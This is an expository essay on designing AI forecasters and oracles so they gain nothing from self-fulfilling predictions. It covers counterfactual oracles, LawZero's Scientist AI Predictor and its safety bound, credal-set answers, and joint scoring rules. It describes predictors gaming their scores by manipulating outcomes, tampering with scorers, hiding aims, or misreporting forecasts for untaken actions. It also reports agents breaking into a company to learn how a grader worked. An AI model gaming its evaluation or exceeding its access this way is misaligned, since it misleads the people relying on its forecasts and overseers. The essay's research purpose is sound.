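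The suspected tampering in Paris is what you would expect from a forecaster who wants to be right, understands how the forecast will be judged, and can influence the result. A trained model may not have the goal of being right, and none of the evidence from Paris bears on whether training would produce that goal. An oracle would also be unable to act physically, as a trader can. The bet on 15 April didn't itself heat the sensor, and an oracle that could only publish a temperature forecast would need one of its readers to go to the airport and heat it.

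## Designs that keep outcomes out of the training signal

An AI system gains by influencing an outcome only if its reward depends on that outcome. When developers compare its answers with events, they can therefore leave out every outcome that the answers might have affected. They still need to make the comparison for other outcomes, because otherwise the system would learn nothing about the world.

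### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, do this by occasionally hiding an answer. They call their design a counterfactual oracle. If the newspaper used one to forecast bank runs, a round of training would go like this:

1. The newspaper asks for the probability of a run by Friday, and the system answers $p$.
2. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a probability of, say, 1 per cent, the answer goes to a sealed automatic scorer and nobody ever reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
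3. After an erasure, the newspaper prints nothing. The scorer waits until Friday, looks up whether there was a run, and rewards the system by a proper scoring rule.
4. Without an erasure, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone looks at the answer. The newspaper then prints it.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(p, y),$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the risk of a run is 0.3 when the newspaper prints nothing. The table compares this reward with the quadratic score of a system that developers score on every published forecast:

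| Forecast | Risk of a run if printed | Expected score on published outcomes | Expected reward of the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.623 | 0.0058 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | −0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 | −0.0040 |

A forecast of 1 would still cause a run in most of the weeks when the newspaper printed it, but the system scores zero in those weeks whatever happens. In the weeks that are scored, the depositors never saw the forecast, so the risk of a run is 0.3 regardless of $p$, and the system's best answer is 0.3.

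Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it from confinement. An ordinary oracle that valued its release would give that answer. The counterfactual oracle would get no extra reward for giving it, because its reward is already settled by the time anyone reads the answer.

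This reasoning requires that the system can't affect the random draw or the scorer. Under the quadratic rule, it expects a positive reward only after an erasure, so it would gain from making erasures more common if it could. Tampering with the scorer is also plausible. According to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 did so mainly to learn how an automatic grader worked and to make their results look legitimate, though the grader didn't check for that. Those agents could run software and reach the internet. An oracle can't do either, but one of its readers might tamper with the scorer's source of data, as somebody may have done with the weather sensor in Paris.

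After a question from Paul Christiano, Armstrong adapted the design to a plain sequence predictor, which doesn't maximise rewards. The predictor gets a special message whenever its output has been erased, and it learns what tends to follow that message.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment in which a simple neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the forecast was public, the profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a public forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8, while a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from rounds in which the forecast was erased before anyone read it. Its error in those rounds fell to zero, but when its forecasts were public, each profit came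 out 30 per cent higher than forecast. The experiment illustrates how much a forecast that is accurate if unread can differ from one that is accurate if published. It doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation, because the network was too simple to be capable of it.

### What the erasures cost

The system learns from very few of its answers. If the newspaper forecasts for 100 banks every week and erases 1 per cent of the forecasts, it will take about 19 years to collect 1,000 scored forecasts. Erasing 10 per cent would shorten this to about two years, but readers would miss one forecast in ten, possibly including urgent warnings. Armstrong and O'Rourke get more scored answers from each erasure by letting many questions share it. Developers could also start by training the system on events that were over before it existed, as Turtel and colleagues did, and use erasures only to keep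 it up to date.

The scorer must also be able to settle each question when nobody has acted on the answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, someone asks whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment even when that answer is erased before they see it.

They warn, too, against putting an erased question to another oracle. Suppose that the newspaper does this with a copy of the same system, which has its own 1 per cent chance of erasure. The scorer will then nearly always compare the original's hidden forecast with a week in which depositors read the copy's forecast. If both give the same number, it is accurate when

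$$p = 0.99\,f(p) + 0.01 \times 0.3.$$

The solutions are about 0.10, 0.61 and 0.88, which are almost the bank's old self-fulfilling forecasts, so hiding answers has barely changed the result. The same thing would happen if rival newspapers used similar oracles and drew their erasures separately, because each system would learn from weeks in which the others had influenced the depositors. To prevent this, the newspapers would have to share a single draw so that they all withheld their forecasts in the same weeks.

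Steven Byrnes, who hoped for a question-answering AI that never reasons about the consequences of its output, suggested asking it about a world without advanced AI. For example, a researcher could ask how a person would be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's if no artificial general intelligence existed. The system doesn't need to consider its own influence to answer this, and Byrnes expected the answers to be less alien than the plans of a system that pursued the cure directly.

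His question also avoids a stranger problem, which discussions of counterfactual oracles have raised. Erasing an oracle's answer doesn't remove other AI systems from the world. If someone asks an oracle to predict the text of a future research paper, a later AI with bad aims might write that paper, and an accurate oracle would show its text to readers today. The later AI would have to make this effort in a world where nobody read the prediction, for the sake of other worlds where somebody did. The problem therefore depends on a contested idea about how such systems would make decisions.

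But nobody can score an answer about a world without AI once AI exists, whereas an erased forecast has a real outcome. Rubi and Johannes similarly conclude in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the counterfactual questions researchers have some idea how to implement are less safe than some they don't know how to implement. Even the safer questions wouldn't guarantee safety, for the reason illustrated by their Harry Potter example.

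### When the unread forecast is the right one

Heitzig objects to asking how likely an event is "assuming I never learn this answer," because the reader who asks already knows they will read the answer and make that assumption false. If what they come to believe affects the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world. Once the newspaper prints its counterfactual oracle's answer of 0.3, the risk is 0.246, and a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know the 0.246.

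The objection does not apply when nobody's reaction affects the outcome, as with tomorrow's rain. It is also weaker when people want a forecast in order to prevent what it describes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks wants predictions that will turn out false because people act on them. A regulator deciding whether to support the bank needs to know how likely a run is if nobody does anything, and a forecast of 0.3 gives that probability. Adjusting it for the regulator's response could be harmful. If the regulator supports any bank with a forecast above 0.2, and the support always works, a forecast of 0.3 prevents the run, whereas an adjusted forecast of zero would leave the bank unsupported.

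An unread forecast can also identify the best option even if its probabilities are wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. If the newspaper asks which of five banks is most likely to suffer a run, the answer might remain correct even though printing it changes the risk at all five.

The newspaper would have to label the number clearly, because most people would read "30 per cent" as a claim about their actual bank. There would then be two probabilities, one for the case where the newspaper published nothing and one for the real situation, where it has published the number. A depositor can't calculate the second from the first without knowing how other depositors will react.

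*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the planning world, the model the system uses to work out its answer. Readers see every forecast, so nobody misses a warning. But the newspaper no longer has any weeks of its own without a published forecast, which it could use to check whether the model represents an uninformed public accurately.

### A predictor trained on a fixed record

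The developers of the Scientist AI Predictor train it only on a fixed dataset of past records, without hiding any answers. Yoshua Bengio is working on it at LawZero, a research organisation. He and his colleagues described it in June 2026 and revised the description in July. In a summary of an interview with Bengio, the podcaster Robert Wiblin compares the Predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

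People write to persuade, reassure and sell, and a system that learns to continue their sentences may pick up those habits along with the facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to prepare the dataset with a step they call contextualisation, which puts every record into one of two forms. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time.

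Suppose the bank's chairman announces that all deposits are safe. The dataset would contain "the chairman said on 3 March that all deposits are safe", which is true whatever the state of the bank. Whether the deposits are safe is a separate variable that the Predictor has to estimate. Suppose also that 90 per cent of such banks are sound, and that the chairman makes this announcement at 95 per cent of sound banks and 90 per cent of unsound ones. The announcement then raises the probability that this bank is sound from 90 to only 90.5 per cent. If a thousand websites repeat the chairman's words, the Predictor learns almost nothing more about the bank, whereas a system that imitated its training text would become more and more likely to write that the deposits were safe.

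The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the data. The prior covers causal models of the world and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a realistic dataset, so a neural network approximates it. The network starts training from random weights instead of an existing language model. A companion system, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. When the record is a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true.

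Training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no update may reward a version of the Predictor because of what happened, or what someone expects to happen, after people saw its answers. The same rule applies when developers choose among saved versions, since that choice could otherwise bring back the selection effects that Krueger and colleagues found. Developers may compare versions only by how well they fit the fixed dataset. The Predictor also keeps no memory of the questions it has answered, which makes it harder for it to carry out a scheme across many of them.

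Bengio and colleagues define this mathematically, using relabellings of future events that leave the past alone and swap only futures that the prior treats as equally likely. If developers applied any such relabelling to everything before training, the training process should behave exactly as before, apart from the labels. A process that favoured predictors for bringing about one of those futures would fail this test, because swapping the futures would change which predictors it favoured.

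One of their examples concerns self-fulfilling predictions. A number goes up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that it will go up, that becomes the true probability. A system could therefore steer the number towards 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever it was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be correct. But the situation is symmetrical around zero, and a consequence-invariant predictor has to respect that symmetry. If it pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down equally hard at −3, so it can't steer towards 5 from every starting point. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on having enough symmetries, and many real outcomes, such as a bank run and a quiet week, aren't equally likely to begin with.

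The definition also applies to training, but a half-trained network can make lopsided errors by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore accept that requiring every intermediate version to be consequence-invariant would be too strict.

### Forecasting the effects of its own forecasts

The Predictor also has to account for its own influence without gaining a reason to use it. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the LawZero project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, regardless of which answer it would actually give.

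For the bank, a program outside the Predictor would ask how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed 0.1, then 0.2, and so on. An accurate Predictor would return 0.1 for the first and 0.158 for the second, which are values of the reaction function $f$. It doesn't choose between the announcements, and it doesn't have to recognise the newspaper's forecast as its own, because the question specifies what the forecast will be. The outside program then looks for a number that stays true when published, written as

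$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's probability and $\tilde{Q}$ is the number that the newspaper publishes. If several numbers qualify, the program has to choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. If none does, as on the road where all drivers switch at the same threshold, it can publish the one that comes closest.

The "do" marks an intervention, so the question is what happens if somebody sets the published forecast to $q$, not what one could infer from seeing it. Suppose the newspaper had printed 0.9 mainly about banks that were already in trouble. A system that treated a forecast of 0.9 as evidence would conclude that this bank was in trouble too and predict a run, even if depositors never looked at the paper. Under an intervention, the forecast can change the Predictor's expectations about the future but not its beliefs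 about the past.

This gives the Scientist AI, unlike counterfactual oracles, an answer to Heitzig's objection, because its published number describes the world in which people have read it. Heitzig agrees with Bengio and colleagues on this point and differs only over how to choose when several numbers meet that condition.

The Predictor still has to learn the reaction function. If the newspaper prints 0.1, the outcome provides evidence about $f(0.1)$ but not about $f(0.9)$. Heitzig lists this as an open question, and Fornasiere and colleagues also consider the accurate evaluation of such questions an unsolved problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Such small experiments might teach the Predictor the general principle, but they seem unlikely to reveal exactly how depositors would react to an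 alarming front page, and printing one as a test would be too risky.

### The safety bound

Before releasing an answer, the outside program also has the Predictor estimate how much publishing it would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified. The program measures the risk by the logarithm of the odds, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a fixed limit. Suppose the harm is the bank run itself, the limit is 0.5, and the probability of a run without a forecast is 0.3. Printing 0.9 would raise the log-odds by about 3.0, and printing 0.6 would raise them by about 1.3, so the program would withhold both answers. Printing 0.1 would lower the risk, so the program could allow it.

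This guardrail works only if the Predictor is honest about harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with publishing nothing. They calculate that increase with the ideal posterior, not the Predictor's own estimates. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

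$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define the two factors, they sort all possible predictors into bands whose members have roughly equal training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialisation. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share of dangerous predictors.

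Here is an invented example with two bands. Among randomly initialised predictors, 1 in 10 million is dangerous in the low-loss band and 1 in a million in the high-loss band, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ is $10^{-6}$. Training makes dangerous predictors up to 50 times as common within either band. The theorem then limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor to $50 \times 10^{-6}$, or 1 in 20,000. If 90 per cent of training runs end in the low-loss band, the true probability is lower still, at most

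$$0.9 \times 50 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 50 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-5}.$$

The proof is essentially this calculation, using the worst share for every band. It is correct, but reassuring only if both factors are small. If training multiplied the share of dangerous predictors by a million, the bound would be 1.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harms require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes a disaster only if it wrongly approves 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If only 1 per cent of predictors with a given loss made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that the calculation is only meant to give a sense of scale and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

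That number depends nearly entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, though. A single mistaken belief, for instance that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1 per cent of predictors in a band had that belief, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they argue that it would usually conflict with the Predictor's other answers, about paraphrases of the same claim or what follows from it, and that training penalises such conflicts. That seems right for a crude misunderstanding but is less convincing for a subtle one on a subject with little data.

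The argument from coordination also doesn't cover harms that need only one error. In the bank run example, the guardrail would let through a forecast of 0.9 if the Predictor mistakenly believed that the risk would be 0.9 even without publication. Predictors with one such mistake may not be rare, so although the theorem still holds, nothing ensures that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. They present this as a plausible argument, not a proof. They also have to assume that a guarded system with the ideal posterior would be safe over a long series of answers, because many small increases in risk could each pass the guardrail and add up. Other assumptions are that the network gets close to the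 posterior on the questions people actually ask, and that words such as "safe" keep their ordinary meaning when the Predictor uses them for unobserved facts.

Neither factor in the bound can be computed directly. The researchers suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. This could show that a proposed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too low, but couldn't prove it right. The low-loss bands matter most, but sampling random networks would hardly ever produce a member of them, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

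### What remains open

Bengio and colleagues specify what a contextualised dataset should look like, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for turning the world's text into one. Such an algorithm would have to decide which records count as verified facts, and if it labelled a false claim as verified, the Predictor would treat that claim as fact. The researchers rely on data checks and cautious probabilities to limit the damage from such errors.

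A trained network could also contain an optimiser that pursues its own aims while the system as a whole gives sensible explanations. Bengio and colleagues think their design makes this harder, because the Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language and those reasons must pass the Predictor's consistency check. They accept that the check could miss beliefs the network never puts into words, so the design addresses the problem only in part. Their guarantee also covers only a single Predictor and does not address what happens when several interact. This could matter because, in the erasure calculation above, a safeguard that worked for one newspaper failed when two copies influenced the same depositors.

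There is no experimental evidence yet. Bengio and colleagues offer theorems and informal arguments and leave empirical validation to future work, while Fornasiere and colleagues say they are building the system step by step and testing each component at increasing scales. There is also little independent assessment. Heitzig discusses the design in detail, but does so while proposing an addition to it.

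In September 2026, Lu and Bengio presented the Predictor as one safeguard alongside restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the supervised AI can't see. In their example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will interrupt an essential service. The agent, which has goals, needs permission to act from a system that is meant to have no goals. This is a reasonable way to use a predictor that nobody has yet shown to be honest, as long as the other safeguards don't rely on its estimates.

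### Training again on a world the predictor has shaped

The dataset must eventually be updated, because a Predictor with no data from after 2026 would soon be of little use. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record what happened after earlier answers and include it in a larger dataset for a later training run. The newspaper's old forecasts will have influenced some of those events. This might seem to bring back the loop in which each forecast shapes the data for the next.

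That depends on what the records contain. Suppose the newspaper printed an 80 per cent risk of a run for many similar banks, and 82 per cent of them suffered runs. If the dataset lists only the banks and their fates, the next Predictor will learn to forecast 82 per cent for such banks. If the newspaper prints that number, the risk will rise further, and the forecasts will drift towards 90 per cent, as they do under ordinary retraining. But if every record includes the forecast that readers saw, the next Predictor can learn that the risk is 82 per cent when the newspaper prints 80 per cent. It then has a better estimate of the reaction function and need not treat 82 per cent as a fact about the bank itself.

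Complete records are easier to keep for a newspaper than for a system that millions of people consult. For example, someone might read an answer and mention it to a friend, who then sells some shares. The dataset might contain the sale but not the conversation. As more people use the Predictor, more of its effects will enter later data unlabeled, and the new Predictor will be trained on them as if they would have happened without its predecessor's predictions.

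Even complete records would cover only the forecasts that readers saw. If the newspaper never prints a forecast of 0.9, training might never correct an early mistake about how depositors would react to it.

None of this rewards a Predictor for steering events. The new version starts from random weights and learns from the record of past events, whichever version caused them. If an earlier version made the bank more predictable, the new one has an easier world to predict, but the earlier version gains nothing and leaves no copies of itself. The main danger is that an earlier version may have accidentally influenced the world in a way that distorts the next dataset. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that nobody has shaped the data towards a harmful end.

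Selecting predictors by track record could still reintroduce a reward for predictions that come true. LawZero can forbid its staff to choose between released versions this way, but it can't stop newspapers from using track records to decide which forecaster to pay for.

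## Designs that limit the predictor's choice among self-fulfilling answers

A perfectly honest predictor can report that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true if the newspaper printed them, but someone or something still has to choose one. If the predictor chooses, it influences whether the bank survives, and a system with a hidden preference could exploit that influence. Designers can instead leave the choice to a written rule, have the predictor publish a range, or ask it what would follow from each action a reader might take.

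### A written rule for the choice

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the program around the Predictor makes its choices by auditable rules. Their examples of acceptable criteria are calibration on the fixed dataset, results on fixed tests, how closely a published number would match the outcome after publication, and the Predictor's estimate of harm.

Most of these measures can't choose among the bank's three correct forecasts. The mismatch between forecast and outcome is zero for all three, and calibration on old data measures the Predictor, not the candidate forecasts. Only the harm estimate differs among them. If the designers name a bank run as the harm, the program will print 0.1.

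If the bank is insolvent, a calm front page could do harm by keeping small savers in it until their money is gone. Designers who defined harm as those losses might build a program that prints 0.9 instead. That program and the one that prints the calm forecast would both be accurate and pass an audit. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm is a normative decision that people should make, and they don't try to settle it. They add that a definition robust enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. In their view, the definition needn't be perfect here because it affects only what the program publishes, not what the Predictor learns. But published forecasts still affect depositors, so a flawed definition could hurt them.

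They don't say who should write the definition, and a publisher, a regulator and the bank's owners would probably write different ones. For some questions, no answer is clearly less harmful than the others. If a poll could make either of two ordinary candidates win, the designers need another rule to break the tie, and whoever writes it is in effect choosing the winner. An audit can expose that rule but can't make it neutral. Still, people can read a written rule in advance and argue about it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a network's weights.

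Depositors may also discover that the newspaper always prints the calmest forecast that could come true. A forecast of 0.1 would then reassure them less, because a bank that could easily have had a run would get the same number. This changes the reaction function, so the Predictor has to estimate how people react to a forecast they know the program selected this way.

When no forecast would come true, the program can publish the one with the smallest mismatch. For example, it might announce whole percentages for the road where all drivers switch at the same threshold. If it announces 50 per cent, the chance of a jam is 10 per cent, a mismatch of 40 points. If it announces 49, the chance is 90 per cent, a mismatch of 41. The program therefore announces 50, and the road probably stays clear. The criterion doesn't favour either outcome, but a detail of rounding can determine which one occurs.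 If the drivers switched just above 50 per cent instead of at 50, the program would still announce 50, but the road would probably jam.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. In the example of the founder whose investors will read the oracle's answer, announcing a 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 chance of success would make that number correct. Instead of choosing one of these, the oracle could announce a credal set, a set of probabilities it treats as admissible.

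It is not enough to require that the set contain the chance of success after people have read it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would again have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig's stronger requirement starts from the fact that a reader may take only part of an answer seriously. Let $f(C)$ now stand for the chance of success if the oracle announces the set $C$. A set is strongly self-consistent if

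$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

Whichever part $C'$ of the set the founder adopts and acts on, the resulting chance must be in the set. Every number in the set must also result from some part of it. The empty set counts as a part, and announcing it amounts to declining to answer, so $f(\emptyset)$ is the chance of success without a forecast, which is 0.4 in the example.

Many sets may satisfy this, but one of them is contained in all the others. This follows from Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski's theorem that any order-preserving operation on a complete lattice has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Sets of probabilities, ordered by containment, form one. Here the operation takes a set and collects the reactions to all its parts. It preserves the order because a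 set that contains another also contains all of that set's parts.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the Knaster–Tarski theorem does not require continuity, and it identifies one specific answer, the smallest strongly self-consistent set. Designers can therefore instruct the oracle to report that set.

The oracle can find that set by starting with the empty set and adding whatever reactions it has to. This is easiest to follow if answers have to be unbroken intervals and if the reaction to an interval always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to single numbers in it. With Heitzig's formula for how people react to single numbers, the steps are these:

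1. If the oracle says nothing, the chance of success is 0.40, so the answer must include 0.40.
2. Announcing 0.40 discourages people a little and makes the chance 0.31. The interval grows to 0.31–0.40.
3. Someone who took only the 0.31 seriously would bring the chance down to 0.23, so the interval grows to 0.23–0.40.
4. The lower end continues to 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, and approaches 0.10, where it stops.

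The oracle reports 0.10–0.40. Heitzig proves that, if the reaction to single-number forecasts is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, the reported range always extends from the probability without a forecast to the equilibrium that repeated correction would reach from there. For the bank, whose risk is 0.3 without a forecast, the same steps give 0.1–0.3. Retraining from 0.3 would move through the same range and end at 0.1, so the oracle in effect reports the whole range instead of only the endpoint.

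If answers don't have to be intervals, the service can also give a correct answer for the road with the shared threshold. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.7 when the service says nothing, and drivers react to the midpoint of whatever set it announces. Announcing 0.7 empties the road and lowers the chance to 0.1, while announcing 0.1 fills the road and raises the chance to 0.9. The smallest strongly self-consistent set is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. This set is correct even though no single forecast is, but few drivers would find it useful.

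The interval can change abruptly. Keep the founder's reactions to single numbers the same, and vary only the chance of success without a forecast:

| Chance without a forecast | Reported interval |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10–0.40 |
| 0.79 | 0.10–0.79 |
| 0.81 | 0.81–0.90 |

The last two rows fall on either side of the unstable forecast of 0.8, so an error of two percentage points in estimating what would happen without a forecast could turn a promising start-up into one that may well fail. The oracle has no choice of answer once it has these estimates, but a system that could bias them could still influence the answer. Heitzig would therefore train the network that estimates reactions for accuracy alone, and keep the search for the set separate, so that no training signal depends on which answer the search finds.

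Designers must still choose between the smallest set and a wider one, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. The smallest set can leave out self-fulfilling forecasts that repeated correction wouldn't reach, as 0.10–0.40 leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig's "even-handed" variant is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the probability when no forecast is made and every single-number forecast that would come true. For the founder, it is 0.10–0.90. She would surely want to know that a confident forecast could have come true, which she can learn only from the wider range.

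### What a wide interval is worth

An interval is useful if the reader would make the same decision at every probability in it. A founder who would go ahead with any chance above 5 per cent can act on an interval of 10–90 per cent as confidently as on a single number. If she needs at least an even chance, she learns from it only that her success depends on how people respond to the prediction. That is worth knowing, but she still has to guess how her investors will react.

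Safety checks can use intervals more easily. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail with a range of harm estimates could approve an action, reject it, or refer it to somebody else. With a limit of 2 per cent risk of harm, for example, it could approve an action estimated at 0.5–1 per cent, reject one at 3–6 per cent, and refer one at 1–4 per cent. Vague estimates are less of a problem here because a person can review the unclear cases.

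Publishing a range also affects the outcome. In Heitzig's fuller version of the example, ambiguity unsettles the founder and moves her chance of success back towards 0.4. When the oracle announces 0.10–0.90, her chance becomes about 0.41. The oracle can calculate this but can't usefully add it to the report, because announcing 0.41 by itself would lower the chance to about 0.32.

Restricting the answer to intervals makes it somewhat looser than the strong definition would suggest. In the simple case, once the oracle has announced 0.10–0.40, the chance of success will lie between 0.10 and 0.31. The interval extends above 0.31 only because it must include 0.40, the chance if nobody had heard anything, so a reader could easily mistake 0.40 for the best case.

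The definition also refers to a single recipient who adopts part of the answer. A front page reaches thousands of depositors, and some will believe the low end of the range while others believe the high end. The outcome will still fall within the range if the oracle has correctly predicted how the crowd will react to the full range. But if a television station repeats only the alarming half of the range to half of the depositors, the depositors are no longer all reacting to the same part, and the definition doesn't cover that case.

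The largest assumption is that the oracle knows how people would react to every possible answer. It could announce any of 5,151 intervals with whole-percentage endpoints, or any of about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ sets if arbitrary sets of whole percentages were allowed. As with single forecasts, only the published answer is tested, so the oracle would have to estimate nearly all of these reactions without direct evidence.

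In the simple interval case, the oracle needs to know far less: only the chance without a forecast and how readers react to the single numbers along the path, such as 0.40, 0.31 and 0.23. This assumes that readers never react more extremely to a range than to the numbers in it, which is false in Heitzig's fuller example. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set in that example contains every number from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered isolated points above, which would be hard to explain to a founder.

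Heitzig shows that if the oracle rounds its answers outwards to a fixed precision, the search ends after a limited number of steps, and the reported range is at least as wide as the exact one. The method also works for forecasts with many outcomes, where the range becomes a many-sided shape. So far the proposal has only proofs and worked examples behind it, so nobody knows how real readers would react to such answers.

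### Asking what follows from each action

A regulator who can guarantee the bank's deposits might ask the predictor how likely a run is with the guarantee and how likely one is without it. If the forecast affects depositors only through what the regulator does, each question has one correct answer, as Boeken and colleagues showed for conditional forecasts. The regulator then decides whether to guarantee the deposits based on which future it prefers.

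Conditional forecasts also remove an ambiguity about what counts as accurate. In the pneumonia example from *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, a forecast of low risk can seem accurate but mislead the people who decide which patients need care. A doctor who asks separately about a patient's risk at home and in hospital knows which setting each estimate applies to.

This works best with one decision-maker and a clear list of actions. If the newspaper's depositors also read the forecast, each makes their own decision, and a list of the regulator's options doesn't cover those decisions. Even with only one reader, a vague list leaves the predictor room to influence the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, gives the example of a diner who asks which restaurant she would enjoy most, without saying what she would order. The predictor can still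 nudge her towards a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal.

The worse problem, as in the Covid-19 example, is that only the forecast for the chosen action ever faces a test. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision-maker who asks an expert about several actions and takes the one with the highest forecast chance of success. In their example, as Hudson retells it, action 1 has a true chance of 0.5 and action 2 has 0.25. The expert earns the logarithmic score on whichever action the decision-maker takes:

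| Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Action taken | True chance of success | Expert's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 |

The expert gains by making action 1, the better action, look worse than it is. The lie halves the decision-maker's chance of success, and nobody discovers it because nobody takes action 1. The forecast for action 2 is honest and will look honest in the expert's record.

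The same problem arises when the forecast for the chosen action is scored with any strictly proper rule that is symmetric, meaning that it treats success and failure alike. Under such a rule, a correct forecast earns its lowest expected score when the odds are even, so the expert in the example would always prefer the decision-maker to take action 2. Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the decision-maker takes the action with the highest forecast. They construct a rule that works, but it has to treat success and failure differently. A developer would need to say which outcomes are better, which Hudson notes is one of the famously hard parts of aligning an AI system.

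*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the care would cut the risk from 90 to 20 per cent. If a predictor gives a single number and maximises its score, it will report exactly 70 per cent. The patients then get no extra care, and nine in ten die. Asking for two conditional forecasts, one with the care and one without, doesn't help by itself, because the predictor can falsely forecast that the care would raise the risk, and the unit again withholds it. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor's expected score is 0.82 with this false forecast and 0.68 with accurate ones.

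One remedy is to occasionally choose actions at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Hudson credits this to a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues, but objects that people can't credibly commit to taking a terrible action, even rarely. An intensive care unit, for example, would have to withhold care from some patients just to test its predictor's forecasts. The method also needs more training data as these tests become rarer.

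### Paying predictors to beat each other

Hudson's alternative is to ask at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of its rivals. If $s$ is a symmetric, strictly proper rule, $a$ the action taken, $p_{i,a}$ predictor $i$'s forecast for it and $q_a$ the true probabilities, then predictor $i$ expects

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a).$$

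The predictors' payments always add up to zero, so a predictor gains only by being more accurate than the others about the outcome of the action the decision-maker takes, not by making that outcome easier to predict.

The decision-maker also has to combine the forecasts in a suitable way. In the main version, she judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it and takes the action that then looks best. The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* calls such a decision-maker optimistic. With two predictors, A and B, Othman and Sandholm's example now works out like this:

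| What the predictors report | Action taken | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives action 1 only 0.2, B tells the truth | 1 | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| A gives action 2 a 0.6, B tells the truth | 2 | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| Both give action 1 only 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the decision-maker takes the worse action, but the arrangement isn't stable. If B reports 0.5 for action 1, she will take it, and B will beat A by 0.223.

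The proof of the main theorem generalises this table to any predictors that all know the true probabilities. In equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Each predictor's expected payment is then exactly zero, because honest reporting guarantees an expected payment of at least zero and the payments add up to zero.

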